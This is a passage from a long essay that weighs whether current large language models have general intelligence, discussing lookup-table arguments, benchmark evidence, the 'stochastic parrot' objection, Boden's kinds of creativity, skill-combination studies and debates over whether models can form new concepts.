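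He is right to be cautious, but how much that should weaken the inference depends on whether an imitation could be this good. Block's table would be too large to exist. By his own rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a much shorter exchange of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and still gets (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. For comparison, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cites an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe.

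Astra's training text came to more than 10¹³ tokens. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word strings. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ of them makes sense, that leaves 10²⁰⁰ sensible strings, and a training text a million times larger than Astra's, at 10¹⁹ tokens, could have contained practically none of them. So when an LLM responds sensibly in a conversation nobody has had before, it can't have looked up the conversation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the simpler example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12. A system that can answer must have something more compact than a list of answers.

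Aaronson reports an answer that several critics gave to John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. They said that to explain how a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this answer extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that whether a program has a mind could depend on its size.

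Block expected the objection about size and answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that anyone who changes the definition to exclude giant tables has admitted that the inner process matters. Both replies are sound, but neither helps much against Chen and colleagues, because a machine that can't exist in our universe can't be an alternative explanation for anything that happens in it.

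Some philosophers also think the table might be intelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) supposes that scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert that program into a table, without a team of writers. McDermott sees no reason to deny the table whatever intelligence the original program had.

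The argument from size rules out pure recall, but it doesn't address the more realistic worry that a system could be something between a lookup table and a mind. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might pick out the word "father" and ask what else came to mind about him. Its two hundred lines of code were enough to fool people for a short time. A network with many billions of weights has room for a vast number of stored fragments and tricks, along with moderately general rules for joining them.

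### Is the evidence the same?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why one result can mean different things in a person and a model. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and E its behavior. Then

odds of G after seeing E = odds of G before × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

The last term is the chance of seeing that behavior without general intelligence. This chance is tiny for a person who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, because nobody can memorize and cross-reference hundreds of thousands of solved problems. It may be much higher for an LLM. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a generally intelligent system would be sure to win, and that the chance of winning without general intelligence is 1 in 1,000 for a person but 1 in 2 for a model. The medal then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 1,000 for the person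 and by 2 for the model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a similar argument in their February 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues. They published a short version in *Nature* and a longer one on Marcus's website. The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) includes a summary by Valerio Capraro, one of the three authors. According to Capraro, claims that AGI has arrived shift the definition of general intelligence, confuse benchmark results with the ability to handle novelty, and ignore that very different processes can produce the same output.

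On the first charge, Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to older definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, that emphasize flexible success in a wide range of environments. They think Chen and colleagues have replaced this with breadth on benchmarks. The criticism is partly right, since an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense has to cope with environments that no examiner selected. But Legg and Hutter also score agents entirely by what they achieve, regardless of their internal processes. It is therefore inconsistent to use their definition as the standard and also object that Chen and colleagues look only at behavior.

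The second charge is stronger. Developers increasingly train on benchmarks, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles other kinds of problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't relying on it. Minor changes to the questions also made their answers unstable. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that better scores can't show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence if the available benchmarks don't test for all of them.

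For the third charge, they cite a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few people would conclude that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a recent comparison, LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

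The difference is real, and it supports the claim that matching answers can come from different methods. However, the researchers found it through a behavioral test that recorded more than the final answer. This suggests responding to the problem by choosing tests on which recall, shallow rules and general intelligence would lead to different results, rather than giving up on behavioral evidence.

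Results since February have weakened some of the reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs had solved only isolated open problems in mathematics, including some of those left by Paul Erdős, and that a few of these had stayed open because they were obscure. This was fair at the time. A paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems, which a reader quoted on Leiter Reports, warned that the right expert could have "easily dispatched" any of the questions it answered. But by September OpenAI's models had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. A choice of easy targets can't explain those results, though they don't settle whether the models reached them by recombining existing techniques.

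They also argued that LLMs struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up, check and correct their work. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index weakens this point, but even the best agent does worse than the freelancer on more than half the projects.

The third premise therefore needs a qualification. We now have a great deal of evidence about LLMs, but because they trained on so much material that resembles the tests, it is comparable to the evidence we have about people only when the task is new to the model as well.

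### The parrot objection and others

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The most important is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. By the authors' standards, these problems only have to be new in the way that an unfamiliar repair is new to a mechanic. They don't have to be revolutionary. "We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein's insights," the authors write, and most people never make a major discovery.

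Taken literally, the objection that LLMs only recombine what they have learned predicts limits on what they can produce. One skeptic on Leiter Reports argued that because LLMs interpolate between examples, they might write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but there was no reason to expect an original proof or another "Eleanor Rigby" from them. LLMs have since produced original proofs, contrary to that prediction.

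Another reader there, who has reviewed research on the inner workings of LLMs with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, doubted that the distinction is still useful. Each input to a network has so many dimensions that practically every new input lies outside the region the training examples cover, so in that technical sense LLMs extrapolate all the time.

A more modest and better objection remains. It accepts that LLMs solve new problems but holds that they do so by combining existing ideas, and that general intelligence includes something more. Assessing it requires distinguishing the levels at which a system can recombine what it has learned, from whole sentences up to abstract methods. Bergen, one of the four authors, concedes in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. Without that understanding, it is equally hard to insist that they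 are parrots or that they aren't.

Other objections concern things people have and LLMs lack, such as a body. The authors reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency: the authors define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it biased to include tasks that involve movement. They could easily fix this by restricting the definition to nonphysical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

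LLMs also don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues don't think this rules out intelligence, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Critics on both philosophy blogs found this reply too hasty. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system would have to work out what is worth doing. Current models show this ability mainly within jobs that people give them. But Legg and Hutter's agents also get their goals from outside, as rewards, so by that definition a system can be highly intelligent without choosing its own goals.

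Current models tend to hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence, but the authors note that people have false memories and biases too. The Sanskrit scholar Elisa Freschi replied on Daily Nous that LLMs make quite different kinds of mistakes from people. Another reader added that a human professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out. These are good reasons to check a model's work, but a system can be unreliable and still have general intelligence.

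Chen and colleagues give their weakest answer to critics who say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of data. They respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. This is true of chess, which both have finished learning, but general intelligence also includes learning games that neither player has seen. Someone who needed ten years for each new game would master only a handful in a lifetime, so slow learning would make that person less general as well as less efficient.

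### Setting the bar lower

Some people argue more directly, from the meaning of the word "general", that current models have general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compared LLMs to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, yet we recognize ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many different jobs. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked that flexibility. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that later AI would likewise improve on the LLMs of 2023, but that those models already had the key property of generality.

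Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed this claim in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that a summer's work could solve computer vision. A more specific problem is that intelligence has no counterpart to the exact notion of generality in computer science, where a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in his comment on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have extended this idea to intelligence.

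In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) dates AGI earlier still, to 2020, when OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could outperform specialized models on a wide range of language tasks. He argues that anyone who has begun to distinguish kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. He himself distinguishes the "immediate" generality of big models from the "eventual" generality of a diligent human, who will in time solve puzzles that a model keeps working on without success. Many people who doubt that current models have general intelligence care most about the second kind.

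*AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 in February 2026. Its author recalls that in 2018 he would have expected an AGI to think, including in novel ways; make plans for things nobody had done before; achieve goals, including intermediate goals it set itself; and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thinks the new models clearly met the first three conditions. They could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blames this on their harnesses and the state of robotics. He calls them "minimum viable AGI", meaning they are just general enough to count as AGI, and acknowledges that they lack much of what people had expected, such as a full solution to continual learning.

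The post gives almost no examples. In the comments, the author said he was not attempting a rigorous argument and hoped to alert people to the danger. Several readers replied that he used the models mostly for programming, where they are at their best. One wanted a stricter rule that would call an AI narrow if it can't do even one computer task that a typical human can. That asks too much, since people have odd gaps too. "Minimum viable AGI" is defensible as a decision about where to start using the label, and today's models meet it more comfortably than February's did. But the post assumes that the models meet its first condition, novel reasoning, which is what the doubters dispute.

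### What AI researchers expected

The survey that people cite most often against the claim is from March 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and 475 AI researchers answered the survey that accompanied it, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

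That question was about what current approaches could achieve in the future, not whether existing models were already AGI. It covered all current approaches, not only language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, suggests otherwise. Presumably most of the 76% would also have denied that the models of early 2025 had general intelligence, but the figure doesn't show this.

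Respondents also answered before GPT-5, Astra and the mathematical results of 2026. Since then, developers have not only scaled models up but also added much more reinforcement learning and given them better tools and ways of keeping notes. It is unclear how much of this the respondents would have counted as a "current approach", so the majority could have been right that scaling alone would fail and still have been surprised by how far the models have come. The panel's report also listed weaknesses, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. Planning has improved a great deal, but models in ordinary use still do not update their weights from experience.

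## What combining existing ideas can achieve

Many people who doubt that LLMs have general intelligence accept that the models solve new problems, but say they do so only by combining ideas people already had. Combinational capability is the ability to produce new results by combining ideas, skills or facts one already has. Whether a system with only this ability would fall short of general intelligence depends on what it can achieve by combining, and on what else a mind does.

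### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Most people in this debate rely on distinctions drawn by Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and describes three ways to produce such ideas.

In combinational creativity, a person joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Shakespeare had Macbeth speak of sleep as a knitter who mends a torn sleeve.

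In exploratory creativity, a person works within an established style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and finds something that its rules allow but nobody had noticed. Writing a new limerick is an everyday example. Boden compares exploratory creativity to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map.

In transformational creativity, a person changes the rules themselves. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to drop the assumption that the carbon atoms in an organic molecule always form an open chain before he could propose that benzene was a ring. Chemists then spent many years exploring the compounds they could now conceive of.

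A new combination surprises us because it was improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning a race, whereas a transformation seems impossible until someone has made it. Boden thinks that the vast majority of what original scientists and artists do is exploration, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, made transformations only rarely. If she is right, a machine that could combine and explore but never transform could still do most of science.

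Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* is being creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. An LLM's training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth* and a great deal of commentary on it. When a model produces a striking comparison, we often can't tell whether it was already in its training text.

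In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for computers. Any program can pair ideas, but 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs, and nearly all of them are worthless. A program would need something like an adult's knowledge of the world to pick out the good ones, and no program had it. One of the best at the time, JAPE, made riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer" from a network of about 30,000 words and a set of handwritten joke formats. LLMs have since learned far more about the world by predicting text, and even their critics now accept that they can combine existing ideas.

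In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi credit LLM-based agents with combination and exploration but not transformation. They discuss GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, spotting a pattern in them and proposing the general rule. They count this as extending known examples, whereas something like inventing a new non-Euclidean geometry would be a transformation. They concede that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

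Boden's terms can also make people complacent. An AI that only combines and explores can still be dangerous, because a new combination of known chemicals can be as dangerous as a new theory of chemistry. Yet *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that academics use Boden's scheme to reassure themselves that such an AI is not really creative, and so is safe to use. The paper also points out that she last revised the scheme before the recent advances in deep learning.

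### Three claims in one phrase

People who call an LLM a "recombination engine" may mean that it splices together pieces of stored text, that it combines learned skills in ways that were not in its training data, or that it can reach whatever follows from the concepts people already have but nothing beyond them. These claims imply very different limits, ranging from a text splicer that would be of little use for research to a system that would outdo every living scientist by reaching everything existing concepts imply.

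Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known statement of the splicing claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often the forms go together, without reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot because chance plays a part in its output and it repeats language without understanding it. They argued that a model trained only on text never has access to what the text is about, and that readers supply the meaning because they are used to finding intentions behind words.

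That description makes two claims, that a model stitches its text together and that the text means nothing to the model. Someone could accept the second claim and still expect the model to prove theorems, since a proof is correct whether or not its author understood it. Only the first claim can be used to predict what a model will be unable to do.

It is also unclear which systems the description covers. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, it fits a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word by looking up what usually followed the last few words. A commenter thought this was unfair to Bender and Gebru, who knew the difference between such programs and modern networks. He read them as saying only that a pretrained model predicts each token from its context, which is true but no longer describes models that have had further training. *Polly Wants a Better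 Argument* likewise notes that the 2021 paper defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, so its argument doesn't automatically extend to models trained by reinforcement learning.

Even if a model has only been pretrained, the fact that it predicts the next token does not imply that it just stitches together pieces of its training text. A network that adds numbers by carrying digits is also predicting the next token.

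### Counting the combinations

The argument from size in the previous section ruled out a table of whole conversations, but not Block's hybrid, which stores shorter pieces and joins them with a few tricks. A count based on skills rather than strings of words is relevant to that possibility.

Take 1,000 skills that a writer can show in a short passage, such as using a metaphor or drawing a conclusion from a general rule. The number of ways to choose five of them is

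1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

With 100 topics to choose from, there are 825 trillion possible assignments. A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If each passage showed five skills on one topic, the corpus would cover at most one assignment in 5,500. A model that can do a randomly chosen assignment is therefore very unlikely to have trained on an example of it.

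This estimate depends heavily on how many skills a typical passage contains. A passage that shows ten skills contains 252 sets of five, and one that shows fifteen contains 3,003. With fifteen skills per passage, the same corpus could in principle cover more than half of the assignments. But asking for more skills at once makes that share very small again. There are about 2.4 × 10²¹ ways to choose eight skills and a topic, and even a corpus with fifteen skills in every passage would cover fewer than one in two million of them.

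The count shows that most combinations are missing from the training data, but not that models can produce them. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models of the time could. They chose 101 language skills, nearly all familiar from textbooks and Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics such as sewing, dueling and beekeeping. A program picked k skills and a topic at random. The model then had to write a sensible text of at most k − 1 sentences that stayed on the topic and showed all k skills. In one assignment, it had to write a few sentences about dueling that included a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical argument and some everyday physics. The researchers tried a few four-skill assignments themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

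GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of the assignments with two skills, 52% of those with four and 36% of those with five, counting the best of three attempts. Seven of the nine other models managed 5% or less on assignments with three skills. Yu and colleagues then made the test harder by removing the most common skills and giving no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 still succeeded on 12% of the assignments with five skills and 8% of those with six.

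To find out how many of these successes were new, they estimated how often a given assignment would turn up in training text. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of times is

p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the average share of sentences that show a given skill, p_t is the share that concern a given topic, and L is the number of sentences. Estimates based on RedPajama, a public collection of training text, are at most 0.0144 for p_s, 0.0022 for p_t and 50 billion for L. For k = 5 the result is about 0.07, so the text would contain at most 7% of the assignments. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least five of every twelve successes were on combinations it had not trained on. For k = 6 the text would contain at most 0.1% of the assignments, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations.

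Yu and colleagues could only check pairs of skills for independence. If some skills tend to appear together, as they might in a textbook on rhetoric, then passages with five of them are more common than the formula suggests. GPT-4 also did the grading. The researchers spot-checked its grades, but they noticed that models were somewhat generous when grading models from their own family. The result for six skills would hold despite moderate errors of both kinds, but the result for five has little margin for error.

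A program that only spliced stored text could also produce new combinations, such as a stored metaphor next to a stored fallacy. But when a text must show six skills in at most five sentences, at least one sentence must show two skills, and every sentence must be about the same topic, such as beekeeping. Fragments from different sources rarely fit together that well. The claim that models only stitch together stored text was therefore already a poor description of the best model of 2023, and current models are far more capable.

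Still, the test has two limitations. The prompt supplied a definition and an example of every skill, so the model didn't have to work out which skills it needed or invent new ones. And a text using a new set of five skills might closely resemble a training passage that used four of them.

### Why prediction would teach a model to combine

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, had already given a reason to expect such results. They assume that understanding any passage takes a random handful of skills. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To know who "they" are, a reader needs some grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and a little knowledge about councils and demonstrations. A model that can't decide who feared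 violence gives each answer a probability of 50% and incurs a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, while a person, who is sure of the answer, would incur none.

Part of a model's prediction penalty is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. Arora and Goyal assume that the avoidable part closely tracks the model's misunderstandings. In the measurements they cite, the avoidable part roughly halves when developers make both the model and its training data ten times larger.

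Suppose a small model misunderstands 10% of passages, and a model ten times larger misunderstands 5%. If we pair the passages at random, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs, so it does at least as well on pairs as the small model does on single passages. Arora and Goyal use this step to prove that the larger model's guaranteed competence on pairs of skills matches the small model's on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and another to sets of eight.

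In the paper's illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at them individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at combining most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so the model can have trained on only a tiny fraction of them. If the paper's assumptions hold, composing skills in new ways is a normal result of learning to predict text.

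The proof takes the scaling measurements as given and does not explain them. It also covers only understanding, which Arora and Goyal test with multiple-choice questions, and not writing. Most importantly, it applies only to new passages of the same general kind as the training text. It gives no reason to expect success on material from outside the training distribution, where the two sides disagree most.

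### Everything that follows from what people know

Composing skills goes well beyond splicing text, but there might still be a limit to what it can achieve. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, AI safety researchers Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025) discuss where that limit could be. They disagree about when AGI will arrive. Demski gave about even odds that an AI capable of rapidly improving itself would exist by 2029, and Benson-Tilsen thought such confidence was unjustified.

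Benson-Tilsen objected that AI learns from data that people have produced, so its progress could stall somewhere in the human range. Demski agreed that pretraining alone is limited to what people can produce in large amounts. Training on human preferences raises that limit to people's ability to tell better answers from worse ones, because we can recognize a good proof more easily than we can find one. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises it further, because a program rather than a person does the grading.

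He then considered what a model might achieve by reasoning step by step from all it has learned. A participant in an earlier discussion had called this the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion one can infer by combining what people already know. Suppose one journal contains a proof that every object of type A has property B, and another contains a proof that everything with property B has property C. If nobody has read both, nobody knows that objects of type A have property C, but the closure includes that fact.

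In mathematics this ceiling is extremely high, because the deductive closure of the accepted axioms includes every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them. Demski thought that a system at this level would beat all human experts on questions that depend on expertise, and would arguably already be quite dangerous. But deduction can't supply facts that nobody has observed, such as which animals live in an unexplored cave.

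Demski therefore proposed a higher ceiling, the inductive closure, which adds whatever one can infer by generalizing from examples. One could take everything that follows deductively from human knowledge, add the patterns one can find in it, deduce what follows from those, and repeat. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained LLMs only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, although it was not in the training data.

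This second ceiling is harder to define, because the same data can fit many patterns, as with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The inductive closure therefore depends on which rules the system can express and which it prefers. Errors also accumulate, because a generalization from true premises can be false, unlike a valid deduction. If each of twenty independent generalizations has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only 36%. A system that repeated Demski's procedure without checking its results against the world would soon hold many false conclusions.

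In July 2025 he doubted that models were close even to the lower ceiling. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way. Their proofs of new theorems tended to assume what they set out to prove. He suspected that these failures came from training that pushed models too far towards giving people the answer they asked for, rather than from an inability to reason. The proofs of 2026 have made these examples out of date, but they don't show how much of the closure models can reach.

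A system at either ceiling would not pass Benson-Tilsen's test for AGI, which is whether it can reach ideas for itself instead of copying them. He calls this having ideas "originarily".

### Why combining is not in itself a limit

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people can think such a wide range of thoughts because thought is compositional. People build complex thoughts out of simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a person can form 100 million thoughts of the pattern "noun, verb, noun". Fodor and Pylyshyn used this as an argument against neural networks, which they believed lacked the necessary structure. Many critics now object instead that these networks only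 recombine what they have learned.

Computer science has a more extreme example. The operation NAND takes two inputs, each true or false, and gives "false" only if both are true. One can build the other basic logical operations from it:

- not A = A NAND A
- A and B = (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B)
- A or B = (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)

Engineers can make any digital circuit out of NAND gates, and a computer built from them can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. If thinking is a kind of computation, as many AI researchers assume, then combining enough of these simple operations could reproduce every idea anyone has had, including Kekulé's ring.

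Even if LLMs only combine what they have learned, that doesn't by itself mean they are limited. Someone who thinks they are limited has to argue either that LLMs combine the wrong building blocks or that they can't find the good combinations.

Kekulé's case shows that what recombination can produce depends on the building blocks. No arrangement of open strings of carbon atoms laid side by side is a ring, but a ring is one possible arrangement of atoms and bonds. Some theorists have concluded that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, in a space of possible rules. Boden replies that transformation changes some of the original rules while exploration leaves them alone, though she admits that the line isn't sharp, since even a trivial change of rule allows something new. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) treats her three kinds of creativity as operations in a search program. There,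 transformation means editing the rules that define an acceptable solution, so the rules are among the building blocks for a program that can do this.

Combining existing ideas is also hard to separate from creating new ones. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) counts blending two ideas into one as a form of combination, but notes that blending involves abstraction and can yield features that neither idea had.

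Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that current models are limited by the building blocks of ideas they work with. On this account, mathematical creativity consists of several separate abilities, such as borrowing an analogy from the sciences, connecting distant fields, and reflecting on how mathematicians work. Gangloff suggests that current models are strong mainly where searching and recombining existing blocks is enough. If so, the other abilities are out of their reach in principle, even with more computing power. Gangloff leaves open whether this is right. The conclusion would hold only if the models' blocks are fixed at too high a level.

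An agent probably isn't limited to recombining what its model has learned, because it can write and run programs, and an ordinary programming language can express any computation. Franceschelli and Musolesi reject this idea, arguing that any tool an agent writes still comes from a probabilistic model of human language and so can only fill gaps in what exists. But they also say that ordinary steps can add up to a creative product. A program can be unlike any other even if each line is quite predictable from the lines before it.

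Their argument works better as a claim about search. A combination can exist without anyone ever finding it. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. They include the best sentence anyone could write within those limits, but nobody would look for it by going through them all. A model does much better because it assigns higher probabilities to promising continuations. Suppose an idea takes twenty steps, and the model gives the right step a probability of 50% each time. About one attempt in a million will succeed, which is practical if a program can check the results. If the probability is 1% each time, the rate falls to one in 10⁴⁰, and no company could run enough attempts.

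Training on text written by people may well teach a model to give low probabilities to steps that depart from how people think. Reinforcement learning can raise those probabilities, but only after the model has occasionally succeeded, so much depends on whether it gets feedback along the way. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right, it needs about 10⁴⁰ tries when it can check only the final result. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about 100 tries per step, or 2,000 in all. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, can catch a faulty step at once, but it can't determine whether a valid step brings the proof closer. In a young science, people may not find out for years whether their approach is right.

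## Forming new concepts, and whether recombination leaves it out

Combining ideas requires existing ideas, which people built up over thousands of years. Before Kekulé could propose that a chain of carbon atoms closes into a ring, someone had to come up with the idea of an atom. Forming a concept means arriving at an idea that nobody supplied and that helps with many further problems. A good concept can make a whole group of theorems easier to find, which is more than the one new theorem a person gets by joining two known ones.

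In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) ranks a theorem from an old preprint as his second-best result, although it is "shockingly easy to prove". Given the right preliminaries, the proof takes a few pages of ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are easier still. The hard part was presumably working out what the preliminaries should be. A LessWrong thread by Putera about a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro includes a similar reminder that mathematicians invent definitions as well as prove theorems. So a model could prove many theorems without showing that it can form concepts.

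### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea originary if someone reaches it independently instead of copying it. A student who works out for herself that there are infinitely many primes has reached an originary idea, even though Euclid had it first. An idea that nobody has had before must be originary, because there was nobody to copy it from. Boden made a similar distinction between ideas that are new to a person and ideas that are new in history.

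Benson-Tilsen thinks that children do most of their learning originarily. A child sees chairs, climbs on them, falls off them, and comes to think of them as one kind of thing. Then she connects that concept with the word "chair". He grants that words matter a lot in thinking, but he doesn't believe the child got her concept from the word. He cites no research on this, though it seems plausible, since toddlers climb onto unfamiliar chairs before they can name them.

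Benson-Tilsen says LLMs don't learn this way. They get their concepts mostly from data that already contains them. They can combine these concepts in new ways and draw conclusions from them, within limits, but the concepts are partial and don't change to fit new circumstances. Human concepts do, as when mathematicians extended the concept of number from counting numbers to fractions, negative numbers and the square roots of negative numbers. He expects any trained LLM to reach a point beyond which it can't use a new analogy, well before people would. He doesn't think continual learning would help if models kept learning the way they do today, because they would mostly pick up more partial concepts from more data.

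He concludes that the question of whether we are getting AGI is really about the ability to gain ideas originarily. He agrees that LLMs are surprisingly capable, but thinks people have considered only one of two explanations. When a model does something we thought required general intelligence, the model may have more of it than we expected, or the task may require less.

He also doubts that training text could teach a model how to form concepts, because hardly anyone writes down how they think. The mathematicians George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard wrote about how discoveries happen, but he considers them exceptions. A published proof leaves out the false starts, the ideas that lasted a few seconds, and the small habits of judgment that led the author to drop them.

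It is less clear that LLMs copy their concepts. Nobody puts concepts into a network, so whatever inside it corresponds to chairs has to form during training, because it helps to predict text. But the people who wrote the text have already done much of the sorting by using one word for the same class of objects in millions of sentences, while a child has to notice that class herself. LLMs and children may therefore differ only in degree. Benson-Tilsen himself guesses that LLMs compress information in interesting ways that people don't, and that researchers might be able to extract some of it.

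### Demski's replies

Demski thought that the LLMs of 2025 were slightly creative, and he saw several reasons to expect more. One was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same text, the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Demski had previously suspected that language models need so much data because they memorize many separate cases where a person would use one general concept. If that were so, the BabyLM models should not have reached even GPT-2's level on so little text.

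Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far weaker than later models. Demski replied that the budgets were small and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4. The result suggests that LLMs need so much data partly because developers have had little reason to use less. But a model could learn a language from less text and still be unable to form a concept that the text doesn't contain.

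Demski also pointed out that larger models tend to learn more from the same data, so poor generalization might just result from small size. Developers had changed their training methods twice in a few years, adding training on human preferences in 2022 and on checkable tasks in 2024, and he expected more such changes. He also described how training might lead to new concepts. A model that practices proving theorems will at first improve its tactics, but at some point it can get better only by inventing abstractions for the problem it is working on.

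Reinforcement learning also weakens Benson-Tilsen's point about unwritten thinking, because a model that learns from its own attempts doesn't need anyone to have written down how discovery works. His best answer is that evolution can use much slower feedback than this training usually does. Evolution can favor a genetic change that makes a mind work slightly better over twenty years of life, just as it favors one that helps within seconds. Developers mostly reward a model for finishing single tasks, which are very short by comparison. A concept often proves useful only after people have used it on many problems, so this training seldom rewards a model for forming one.

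Demski worried that the argument lets people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet, just as believers in a "god of the gaps" credit God with whatever science has not yet explained. Benson-Tilsen answered with the example of someone who watches carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicts a carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after engineers came up with other technologies.

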